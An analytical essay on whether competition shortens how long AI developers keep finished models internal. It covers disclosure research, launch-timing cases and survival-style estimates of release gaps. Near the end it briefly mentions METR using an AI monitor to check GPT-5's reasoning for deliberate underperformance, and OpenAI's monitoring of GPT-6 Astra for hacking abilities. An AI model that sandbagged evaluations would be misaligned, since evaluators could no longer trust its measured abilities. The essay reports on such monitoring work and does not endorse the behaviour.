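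### Whether companies with fewer rivals disclose less

Studies of corporate disclosure seem at first to support the argument from competition. Ali, Klasa and Yeung (2014), in *Industry concentration and corporate disclosure policy*, compared American industries using the Census Bureau's measures of concentration, which show how far a few firms dominate an industry's sales. In more concentrated industries, managers published earnings forecasts less often and looked less far ahead, and analysts rated the firms' disclosure lower. When these firms raised money, they preferred private deals, which require very little disclosure, to selling more shares to the public.

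But concentration is a poor measure of how safe a company feels from competitors. An industry with five large firms is highly concentrated, yet each firm may watch the others constantly. The AI frontier, with perhaps five to seven developers, is much more like this than like a monopoly. Ali and colleagues thought that firms in concentrated industries disclosed less "presumably due to proprietary costs", meaning the harm from telling competitors something useful. If so, their result may show what happens among a few interdependent rivals, and would predict secrecy at the AI frontier today. The study also compares industries that differ in many other ways, so it can't establish that concentration caused firms to disclose less.

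Tariff cuts offer a better test because they suddenly expose American manufacturers to more foreign competition, for reasons that have little to do with how much any one of them discloses. Huang, Jennings and Yu (2017), in *Product Market Competition and Managerial Disclosure of Earnings Forecasts*, compared the change in annual earnings forecasts at firms affected by large tariff cuts with the change at other firms. Forecasts became significantly less common after the cuts. The decline was larger where imports rose more and where a forecast was more likely to be useful to competitors. Ryou, Tsang and Wang, in *Product Market Competition and Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility Disclosures*, found that firms also published fewer and shorter social responsibility reports after tariff cuts.

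Competition may also reduce outside scrutiny. *Financial analyst coverage for U.S. firms facing foreign competition* found that fewer analysts followed the affected manufacturers after large tariff cuts between 1984 and 2005.

*Industry Peer Competition and Management Earnings Forecasts* describes earlier findings as mixed, with the answer depending partly on how researchers measure competition. The kind of competitor may also matter. Some evidence suggests that firms disclose less when they face more existing rivals but more when new firms might enter, perhaps because a gloomy forecast discourages newcomers. On what happens when competition increases, the tariff studies deserve more weight than the comparison between industries, and they are evidence against the argument.

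Fear of helping rivals plausibly explains the silence, because firms disclose more when their secrets are better protected. In some American states, courts will stop an employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably involve using the old employer's secrets. *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* reports that after a state's courts adopted this doctrine, firms based there published forecasts more often and for periods further ahead. The effect was larger for firms that faced more competition or spent more on research. California's courts reject the doctrine, so developers there, including OpenAI and Anthropic, lack this protection.

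Large firms may have more to protect than small ones. When South Korea relaxed a rule that made manufacturers publish a breakdown of their costs, firms with high market shares and unusual cost structures were less willing to keep publishing it, according to Berger, Choi and Tomar (2019). Firms that stopped publishing went on to make higher gross profits, but their shares became harder to trade. This reasonably supports the idea that a dominant leader would hide more. It also shows that secrecy has drawbacks even for a firm that is ahead, some of them imposed by investors.

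None of these studies is about withholding a product. A manufacturer that stops publishing forecasts still sells everything it makes, so the findings apply better to system cards and risk reports than to model releases. An AI company under competitive pressure might well sell its model sooner and say less about how it works.

### The transistor and the secret cipher

AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, but it still revealed one of the twentieth century's most important inventions and helped others manufacture it. Scientists at Bell Labs, its research arm, built the first working transistor in December 1947, and Bell Labs announced it to the press the following June. In 1952, Bell taught other companies how to make transistors, for a $25,000 advance on royalties. One of them, Texas Instruments, was selling silicon transistors by 1954.

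Antitrust pressure may well explain why Bell's licences were so generous. The US government sued in January 1949, accusing Bell of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The lawsuit came seven months after the announcement, so it can't have caused it. A settlement in 1956 forced Bell to license all its existing patents without charging royalties. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared Bell's patents with similar patents owned by others and found a lasting increase in how much inventors built on Bell's after the settlement. A 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues put the increase at 17%, mostly from young and small companies.

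The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. Within the industry, Bell was still the dominant buyer and seller of equipment, and free patents were apparently not enough to make competing with it worthwhile. A rule that makes a dominant AI developer share its technology might likewise help companies in other fields a lot but would-be rivals very little, so it might be a poor replacement for competition.

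Bell also had little to lose by sharing. It earned its money from telephone service at prices that regulators controlled, and many of the transistor's early uses, such as hearing aids and portable radios, were in markets where it didn't compete. But an AI developer's closest competitors would be among the first to use whatever it shared. The Bell case is evidence against the idea that a company without rivals always hides its best work, though an unregulated company whose licensees directly threatened it might have behaved very differently.

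Public-key cryptography is a much better example of successful secrecy. It lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and it now protects most internet shopping and banking. James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. GCHQ kept all of this work from the public until December 1997.

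By then the world had been using the idea for two decades. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California, published their version in 1976, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came up with essentially Cocks's method in 1977. This didn't prompt GCHQ to disclose its own work. It had no customers to lose and no investors to impress, and an intelligence agency has obvious reasons to keep its knowledge of ciphers secret. Competition did make the capability public about four years after Cocks's discovery, but through other researchers.

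This part of the story applies fairly well to AI. If an AI company keeps a model internal, the public may still get an equally good one from a competitor, and this could take only months if rivals are close. Outsiders would then be wrong only about which company got there first and how far ahead it was. They would learn much less if the company had used those months to build something better. GCHQ does not seem to have done this, and apparently made little practical use of its discovery.

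### An invention that helps make the next one

An AI model can be useful every day it stays internal, because it can write code and run experiments for the people building its successor. An unpublished protein structure does much less for its owner, although it can help with follow-up work. The transistor eventually helped engineers design better transistors, through its use in computers, but that took many years.

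Being able to use a finding privately gives the researcher a reason to publish later. In the example above, a researcher with a 5% monthly risk of being overtaken published after three months. If keeping the finding private also earned her an extra 3% of its value each month, because she alone could use it, she would wait four months. If private use earned her 6% a month, she would never gain by publishing as long as the risk stayed at 5%. More intense competition could still make her publish, but later than it would without private use. At a 10% monthly risk, she would publish after three months instead of one.

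A company that releases a model can keep using it, but is no longer its only user. Suppose two companies each have 12 months of work left on their next model, and one of them has just finished a model that lets its staff work 1.5 times as fast. If it keeps the model internal, it finishes in 8 months, four months ahead of its rival. If it releases the model, both finish in 8 months and it loses that lead. If the new models then speed up both companies' work, a four-month lead will represent a larger difference in capability than it does now.

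Now suppose the rival has an equally good internal model. It will finish in 8 months whatever the first company does, so the first company loses nothing in this respect by releasing. Close rivalry can therefore reduce the disadvantage of releasing, but only if the rival has built models of similar ability, and a company usually has to guess this from the rival's releases. The four months are also an upper limit. If both research teams spend much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments, a faster way to write code will save them much less.

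## Rival launches that brought AI releases forward

If competition forces companies to release models, some launches should have happened earlier than planned because of something a rival did. A company that launches a week after its rival may have moved its launch forward in response, or it may have picked the date months before. Journalists often give the first explanation, and sometimes they are right.

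A launch counts here as brought forward if the company had already planned it, moved it to an earlier date after a rival acted, and someone in a position to know says the rival was the reason. Launches that were only close together count as coincidence until there is better evidence.

Some real cases will fail this test because companies rarely publish their internal schedules. A company that expects a rival to launch in mid-May might also choose early May from the start, so that no date moves. Stated reasons can be unreliable too, since employees who talk to reporters anonymously may know only part of the story, and executives don't like to admit that they rushed.

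### Chatbots before and after ChatGPT

The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 comes closest to showing that a rival brought a release forward. *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, cites four people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Sam Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One person recalled the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

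The case meets all three conditions, though a date that officials "considered" is weaker evidence than one they had set, and the sources are anonymous and were speaking more than three years later. An older account makes the plan look even less firm. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes a February 2023 Forbes article reporting that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. "None of us were that enamored by it," said Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders. The two accounts are compatible, since a rumour about a rival could easily have led OpenAI to release a product that few people there felt strongly about.

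The rumour was true, but Anthropic does not seem to have been about to launch. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. So OpenAI may have hurried because it overestimated the risk that Anthropic would launch first, much as structural biologists overestimate their chances of being scooped.

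OpenAI also did not rush out its best model. ChatGPT put a new chat interface on an older model from the GPT-3.5 series, while the company was already using GPT-4 internally. Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* describes how strongly GPT-4 had impressed Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March 2023, the month given in the plan that Reuters' sources described. The rumour brought ChatGPT forward by more than three months but apparently did not change GPT-4's release date.

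Anthropic's release of Claude is harder to judge. The company began releasing it in early 2023, explaining that "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". No previously planned release date is known, so this can't be counted as a launch that Anthropic brought forward, but companies rarely state so plainly that other companies' releases affected their own. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up AI progress and tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and once others had released something similar, Claude would demonstrate less that was new. The timing fits the argument from competition, since Anthropic held its chatbot back while it had little public competition and released it soon after it had some. But the reason it gave was caution about AI progress rather than fear of losing customers, and it had few customers to lose by waiting.

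Google also had an internal chatbot, LaMDA, which had made headlines months before ChatGPT came out, when a Google engineer said it was sentient. Large companies had reasons for caution that OpenAI mostly lacked. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) recalled that Microsoft had taken down its chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, after users got it to produce racist messages, and that Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a tool for summarising science, after three days in November 2022. A Google employee told the paper that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for". Google's reluctance to release its chatbot may therefore have had more to do with its reputation than with any comfortable lead.

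Google responded quickly to ChatGPT. It declared a "code red", an internal emergency (Fortune, 2025), and announced Bard on 6 February 2023, with promotional material that included a factual mistake about a space telescope. Google gave Bard to selected testers first and opened it to the public in Britain and the United States in March, using a lightweight version of LaMDA that needed less computing power. ChatGPT probably prompted the decision to release Bard, but there is no earlier planned date to compare with the actual release. In one respect the case is stronger evidence than a changed date would be, because Google had shown little sign of wanting to release LaMDA to the general public at all.

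### GPT-4o and the day before Google's conference

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and probably knew about the timing. According to the best-known reporting on the launch, by the Washington Post, in the version published by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and some of the safety team felt pressed to speed up their testing to meet it. It is unclear from that account whether Google's conference determined the date.

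In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI had moved up the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google by a day. If they are right, a rival's launch did bring GPT-4o's release forward. But a plaintiff's allegation is weak evidence until documents or witnesses support it, so for now the reason for the suspicious timing remains unproven.

The new voice mode that OpenAI previewed that day attracted much of the attention, but most paying subscribers waited until September to get it. Users got the model's text and image abilities soon after the announcement.

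### DeepSeek and o3-mini

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, it worked through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek said it had trained R1 at a fraction of o1's cost, and a week after the release the shares of several large technology companies fell sharply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive and promised, in a post quoted by BGR, "We will pull up some releases."

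In an unusually clear public statement, a chief executive named the rival, said that it was "invigorating", and announced that launches would come sooner, though he did not say which ones.

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, in line with a schedule set before DeepSeek's R1 appeared, so it doesn't count as a release that a rival brought forward. OpenAI had announced in December that the model could be out by the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, Sam Altman said that his company had finished a version and would release it in "~a couple of weeks". It came out exactly 14 days later. TweakTown's *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3, shortly after de-hyping 'superintelligence' claims* presented the release as a quick answer to DeepSeek, but BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* had noted before the launch that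 the schedule was not necessarily connected with R1.

DeepSeek might have affected who could use o3-mini. On 23 January Altman said that free users would get the model too, and three days later he promised paying subscribers 100 queries a day, as BGR reported. Competition from a free rival is an obvious reason to offer more access, but no source gives it as OpenAI's reason, and both statements came before the fall in share prices.

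OpenAI was slower to release the full o3, the stronger model in the family, which it had shown off in December. In February, a couple of weeks after promising to bring releases forward, Altman said the company would drop the separate release of o3 and build its features into GPT-5, because the product range had become too complicated. OpenAI later reversed this and released o3 on 16 April. Competition from DeepSeek may have sped up some releases, but it did not get OpenAI's best announced model to the public quickly.

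### Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2

On 18 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which topped several rankings. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 29 days after GPT-5.1, which was fast by the company's own standards. The previous gap was 97 days, based on the release dates Hall gives in *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*: 7 August for GPT-5 and 12 November for GPT-5.1.

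Tom Warren of The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it forward because of pressure from competitors. Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* (2025) quotes him giving 9 December as the new date. If his sources were right, this launch meets all three conditions. It came two days after the reported date, but launch dates often slip.

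OpenAI's executives denied it on the record. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, said that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Max Schwarzer, who leads post-training, told reporters that "this specific week we talked about many months ago", as quoted by VentureBeat. His account of the original plan contradicts that of Warren's sources. Schwarzer gave his name and was in a position to know, but his company had reasons to play down any hurry. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that OpenAI faced lawsuits and a good deal of criticism for rushing models to market.

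Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that outside customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks", so OpenAI had finished the model before Altman's code red memo. Google may still have changed the launch date, because Gemini 3 came out almost two weeks before the memo. If "several" meant three, the testers got GPT-5.2 around 20 November, two days after Gemini 3.

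Garner's *When Speed Beats Perfection* also reports that some employees wanted more time and that managers overruled them, but the account is second-hand and deserves little weight. A code red was also less exceptional than it sounded. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had used code reds before to focus staff on one goal.

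A shift of up to 20 days seems plausible but unproven. However, the code red delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents. According to Wall Street Journal reporting, summarised by Keegan in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, Altman also told teams to pause work on the Sora video app and on the company's longer-term pursuit of AGI. So the pressure may have brought one model's release forward, but it probably slowed some of OpenAI's more ambitious work.

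### Close dates in 2026

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) noted that the launches came within minutes of each other and that both companies presented their models as useful for much more than coding. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called the models "dueling". No one has produced a previously planned release date for either model or a witness who says one company reacted to the other. Neither company could have trained and tested a model in minutes, so a last-minute reaction could have changed only the day or hour of release.

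As in February, the launches in early September came close together, but the dates alone don't show that any company brought a release forward. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI had described Astra's hacking abilities on the day of Anthropic's launch, either to share the attention or, possibly, as the next step in a plan it had been following for weeks.

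### What the public got sooner

| Launch | Earlier plan | Sooner date after a rival's move | Who gives the rival as the reason | What users got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | March 2023, not firm | Yes | Unnamed insiders | An older model with a chat interface |
| Claude, 2023 | None known | Release, but no date to compare | Anthropic, for reasons of its own | A chatbot first trained in 2022 |
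| Bard, 2023 | None known | Release, but no date to compare | Press accounts | A smaller LaMDA, for testers first |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Alleged | Alleged | Plaintiffs in a lawsuit | A new model, with its voice mode months later |
| o3-mini, 2025 | End of January | No | Nobody with inside knowledge | A small model, on schedule |
| GPT-5.2, 2025 | Later in December, disputed | Reported and denied | Unnamed insiders | A finished model, up to 20 days early |
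| February and September 2026 | None known | None known | Nobody | New models |

There is no good evidence in any of these cases that a rival made a company release its strongest model when it would otherwise have withheld it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o come closest, because OpenAI offered them as its best models at the time. But a rival can at most have shifted GPT-5.2's release date within a single month.

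Outsiders disagreed about whether GPT-5.2 was "Garlic", the code name of a model that The Information had reported OpenAI was developing. Kahn wrote that it was, and noted that the day before the launch Altman had posted a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic. VentureBeat described Garlic as a more fundamental redesign, due in early 2026. OpenAI therefore either hurried out its widely awaited model, if Kahn was right, or launched a lesser one and kept the more important model internal, if VentureBeat was.

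Launching a few weeks early also does little to narrow the gap between a company's best model and what the public can use. Suppose again that the company's best model improves by one point a month on some index. Launching 20 days early narrows the gap by about two-thirds of a point, and only for those 20 days, unless the next model also comes early.

ChatGPT's launch had a large effect without introducing a new level of capability. Software developers could already pay to use OpenAI's models from the same series, but ChatGPT let anybody try one for free, and within two months the industry had changed its plans. If Reuters' sources are right, rivalry brought AI to public attention months sooner, with a model that was not OpenAI's best.

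### What hurried releases left out

GPT-4o is the clearest example of shortened testing. OpenAI had promised the White House in the summer of 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that staff had one week the following spring to test for catastrophic risk, and that the company had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. A member of the team responsible for the tests acknowledged in Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* that the timing had been tight, and said they were "rethinking our whole way of doing it". This is fairly strong evidence that a deadline cut testing short, because it comes partly from people who did the testing. The claim that a rival caused the deadline is, again, only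 an allegation.

Documentation has also come late. OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025, less than a week after Altman promised to bring releases forward, but did not publish the system card until 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without the equivalent document, which it calls a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published it when Fortune (2025) reported on the matter a week later.

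Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But for the first weeks, people could use the model without being able to read what Google had found out about it. Nobody has shown that competitors caused either delay, but they might have. Customers pay for the model and few of them wait for the documentation, so a developer under pressure would naturally postpone the documentation. This is consistent with the tariff studies, in which American manufacturers facing foreign competition kept selling their products but told investors less.

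Companies under pressure don't skip every precaution. OpenAI had planned to offer an "adult mode" in ChatGPT in December 2025. The week it launched GPT-5.2, with Google apparently ahead, OpenAI postponed the mode until the first quarter of 2026 because it was still working on how to tell teenagers from adults.

### Why launches close together prove so little

Companies now release models so often that some launches will fall on the same day by chance. If two companies each launch 12 models or updates a year, on random days out of 250 working days, the chance that they share at least one launch day is about 45%. With three such companies, the chance that at least two share a day is about 84%. In practice, companies avoid holidays and like to have something to show around the big conferences, which makes coincidences even more likely.

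Companies also copy each other's research, which can make similar products appear together even if nobody changes a launch date. Reuters reported that around late 2024 Dario Amodei moved Anthropic's researchers on to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's success with them. When Anthropic's Claude Code became popular a year later, OpenAI put more resources into Codex, its own coding product. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, says that after every Anthropic release "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa". He may be right. Competition does influence what companies build over many months, but that is little evidence of whether they release the best of it.

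Suppose a company sells a model that scores 100 on some index and has two better unreleased models, which score 104 and 110. A rival releases a model that scores 103. The company releases its 104 the next day, and everyone reports that the two companies are about equal. They would have reported the same thing if the 110 did not exist. The quick reply should make observers a little suspicious, because a company can respond within days only if it already had a finished model.

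Not all of the models launched in September were their companies' strongest, either. Flash is Google's line of smaller, faster models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were reserving some capabilities for selected users.

Even when a company launches its best model, it can soon have a better one. On 5 February, Anthropic and OpenAI both seemed to be releasing their most capable models. Nineteen days later, Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview.

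## How long finished models stayed internal

Mythos Preview is unusual because Anthropic published the date its staff began using it. For most models, outsiders know only the release date and have to work out when internal use began from leaked memos, interviews and passing remarks. The resulting estimates of the time before release are rough and depend heavily on which event is treated as the start.

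### Where to start counting

The best-known figure is about seven months for GPT-4. In *How useful is the information you get*, a blog post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Buck and Anders count from the end of pretraining in August 2022 to the release in March 2023. Stix and colleagues give six months, which is also defensible because staff can't use a model as an assistant until after post-training.

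Buck and Anders also write that OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when a research project called "Q*" already existed, to o1's release in September 2024. Ten months is a fair measure of how long OpenAI kept an important advance quiet, but it probably overstates how long a finished model stayed internal, because OpenAI may have had only a promising method in November 2023. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know when staff could first use something like o1.

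The only clue for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is Dario Amodei's remark in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier, roughly between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released the model in June 2024, two to five months after training. But it released an upgraded version under the same name that October, and if Amodei meant that one, the gap was six to nine months.

The evidence for 2026 is a little better. In March, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* described a memo in which Altman told staff that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud and that he expected a "very strong model" in "a few weeks". Outside observers later concluded that Spud was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to paying subscribers on 23 April. The release came a month after news of the memo, but pretraining may have ended some time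 before Altman wrote it.

OpenAI was running GPT-6 Astra by 7 August. On that day, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and began monitoring all use of it with tools. An unofficial fact sheet, *GPT 6*, estimates that pretraining ended around July. Internal use also no longer starts on a single day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment test that Astra models had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before most staff could use them as coding agents.

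The start of the internal period is unknown for most of the main models of 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 before its release, and in November METR also evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. Both models therefore worked before the public got them, but the gap could have been two weeks or six months.

| Model | Start date used | Restricted release | Public release | Time gap | Source for the start date |
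|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, first version | Training, spring 2022 | | Early 2023 | About 10 months | Anthropic |
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | Buck and Anders |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, early 2024 | | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months | Amodei |
| o1 | Research project known, November 2023 | | September 2024 | About 10 months | Buck and Anders |
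| o3 | Public demonstration, December 2024 | | 16 April 2025 | At least 4 months, roughly | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | None known | | 7 August 2025 | Unknown | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | None known | | 19 November 2025 | Unknown | |
| GPT-5.2 | Customer testing, November 2025 | | 11 December 2025 | At least several weeks | Kahn |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None | 6 weeks to partners | Anthropic |
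| GPT-5.5 | End of pretraining, reported March 2026 | | 23 April 2026 | At least 1 month | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | None known | 9 June 2026, as Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Probably under 9 weeks | Inferred |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal testing, by 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Planned for soon after | At least 4 weeks | OpenAI |

The figure for Fable 5 is an inference. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. On 7 April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its most capable model to date and said it was still developing the next generation. If Anthropic's staff could not yet use Mythos 5 on that day, the public waited at most nine weeks for Fable 5.

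Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but it did release Fable 5, which was about as capable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained, and Fable 5 as broadly comparable to Mythos 5 where Fable 5's safeguards don't interfere. So for most purposes the public waited 105 days, from 24 February to 9 June, for the level of ability that Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview. The public still didn't have that level of ability for hacking, because Fable 5 passed hacking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It did the same with certain requests about biology, and by 11 June Anthropic had extended this to certain requests about building frontier AI models.

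### From a clear lead to a close race

OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for seven months before releasing it, while the company was well ahead of its competitors. Korinek and Vipra (2024) recall in *Concentrating Intelligence* that even in September 2023, half a year after its release, GPT-4 had a significant technological lead and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where users compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. OpenAI's latest model ranked first and Google's second, but users were expected to prefer OpenAI's answer to Google's only about 55% of the time. The four leading companies had all released or updated their best public models within the previous three months. OpenAI had also repeatedly released an update shortly after losing first place, for example when Google overtook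 it in August 2024.

If competition shortens the time finished models stay internal, the gaps in 2024 and 2025 should be clearly shorter than GPT-4's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was, assuming Amodei meant the June version. But OpenAI's reasoning models don't fit this prediction well. Even if ten months is too long an estimate for o1, OpenAI released o3 almost four months after showing it publicly, and its gold-medal mathematics model was also months from release when the public learned of it in the summer of 2025.

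A defender of the argument could reply that OpenAI had close competitors in ordinary chatbots but none in reasoning models, the kind it was holding back, until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. This is reasonable and may well be right about o1, but it works less well for o3, which stayed unreleased for nearly three months after R1 came out. The reply also makes the argument harder to test, since almost any new capability gives the company that discovers it a lead for a while.

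The fairest comparison over time uses one company and one start date. Counting from the end of pretraining, OpenAI took about seven months to release GPT-4, a month or somewhat more to release GPT-5.5, and perhaps one to two months to begin releasing Astra. This big drop is more impressive because developers now do far more training between pretraining and release than they did in 2022. But the comparison covers only three models, and it relies on a leaked memo for one and an outsider's estimate for another.

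The releases have also become smaller. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 six weeks after GPT-5.4, a pace that Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, connected with fierce competition for business customers and a move towards continuous, incremental updates. A modest improvement on a model that is already on sale presumably needs less testing than GPT-4 did, so a company could release small improvements within weeks and still take a long time to release a large one, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

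### Redwood Research's judgment

Buck and Anders write that AI companies now tend to release models fairly quickly after training and evaluating them, largely because of growing competition. They argue that OpenAI's lead has shrunk so much since ChatGPT that the company "probably can't afford to sit on a leading model for seven months anymore".

The post is better known for Buck's median guess that inside access to an AI company is about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He was estimating the value of everything insiders know to someone trying to make AI go well, not the typical release delay. He considers what insiders know about safety training more important than their early access to models. He also says he isn't very sure of the figure.

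The judgment about prompt releases is an informed impression, supported by two old examples of slow releases, and the 2026 releases partly fit it. GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Astra all seem to have come out within a couple of months of being ready for use, even though OpenAI deliberately delayed Astra. Buck and Anders measure delays only from the end of evaluations, which makes them look even shorter.

Mythos Preview is the obvious exception. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote, adding that Anthropic had at least published test results about a month after internal use began. That is a good answer to the paper's question of how much outsiders know, but it doesn't support the claim that companies let people use their models promptly.

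Buck and Anders also expected the trend to reverse if one company pulled clearly ahead, for instance because its AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic may show signs of this. Three of its models, finished between July and October 2026, were still unreleased when METR reported on them on 5 November, according to The Indian Express. But the oldest had waited at most about four months, well short of GPT-4's seven. Anthropic also did not appear to be far ahead. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed in September that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. The four-month wait would be mild evidence against the judgment itself if the race was close, but it would fit the predicted reversal if Anthropic had a hidden lead.

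### Counting models that are still waiting

Leaving out unreleased models like Anthropic's three makes the average gap between finishing and releasing a model look too short, because the models released so far include all those released quickly but only some of those held longer.

The bias is worst for recent models. Suppose a company finished a model in July 2026 and plans to hold it for seven months. It will come out in February 2027, so a table made in November 2026 could not include its gap. Any model in that table that was finished in July or later must have had a gap of four months or less. The latest rows would therefore tend to show short gaps even if companies had not changed their behaviour since 2022.

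Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends and some patients are still alive. They know how long these patients have survived so far, but not how long they will live. They usually use the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each patient for as long as the researchers observed them.

In an invented set of eight models, developers released five after 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 months and still hold the other three, which are 4, 6 and 6 months old. The median delay of the five released models is 3 months. Including the held models means calculating, for each month in which a release happened, the fraction of models still waiting that were not released, then multiplying these fractions together.

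| Months since the model was ready | Models still waiting | Released at that point | Fraction that keeps waiting | Estimated share still unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 33.3% |

One of the eight models comes out at two months, leaving 7/8 unreleased. Two of the remaining seven come out at three months, which lowers the share to 7/8 × 5/7 = 62.5%. Five models reach four months, including the held one that is exactly four months old. One of the five comes out, and the share falls to 62.5% × 4/5 = 50%. The held model then drops out of the calculation because nobody knows what will happen to it next. One of the three models left comes out at five months.

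The median wait, the time by which the estimated share of models still unreleased has fallen to half, is 4 months instead of 3. (The share stays at exactly half until month 5, so some statisticians would report 4.5.) By this estimate, a third of models wait longer than 5 months, though none of the released models did. The estimate doesn't extend past 6 months because no model in the set is older than that.

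In this example, the three held models can't change the median much. Even if the developers never release them, half of the eight models will have come out by month 4, and the median for all eight can be no higher than 4.5 months. The mean is 3.4 months for the released models and at least 4.1 for all eight, but it has no upper limit because one model could stay internal for years. METR found, for example, that Anthropic had a model from 2022 that it had never released.

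The method assumes that a held model is as likely to be released next month as other models were at the same age. That is doubtful for AI. A company may be holding a model because it is the best one, or because the company never meant to sell it. In either case, the method will make releases look faster than they are. The method also works only if the held models are known. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's three because METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company, and no one has published a similar count for its rivals. Running the method on the real table would give false precision, because the table has so few models and so many different start dates.

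### Other reasons for the waits

Safety testing, as well as competition, could have changed since 2022. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said it had spent six months making the model safer and better behaved. If that work took up most of the seven months GPT-4 stayed internal, later models may have come out sooner partly because companies had more practice at testing. They can also automate some of the testing now. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system read through the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

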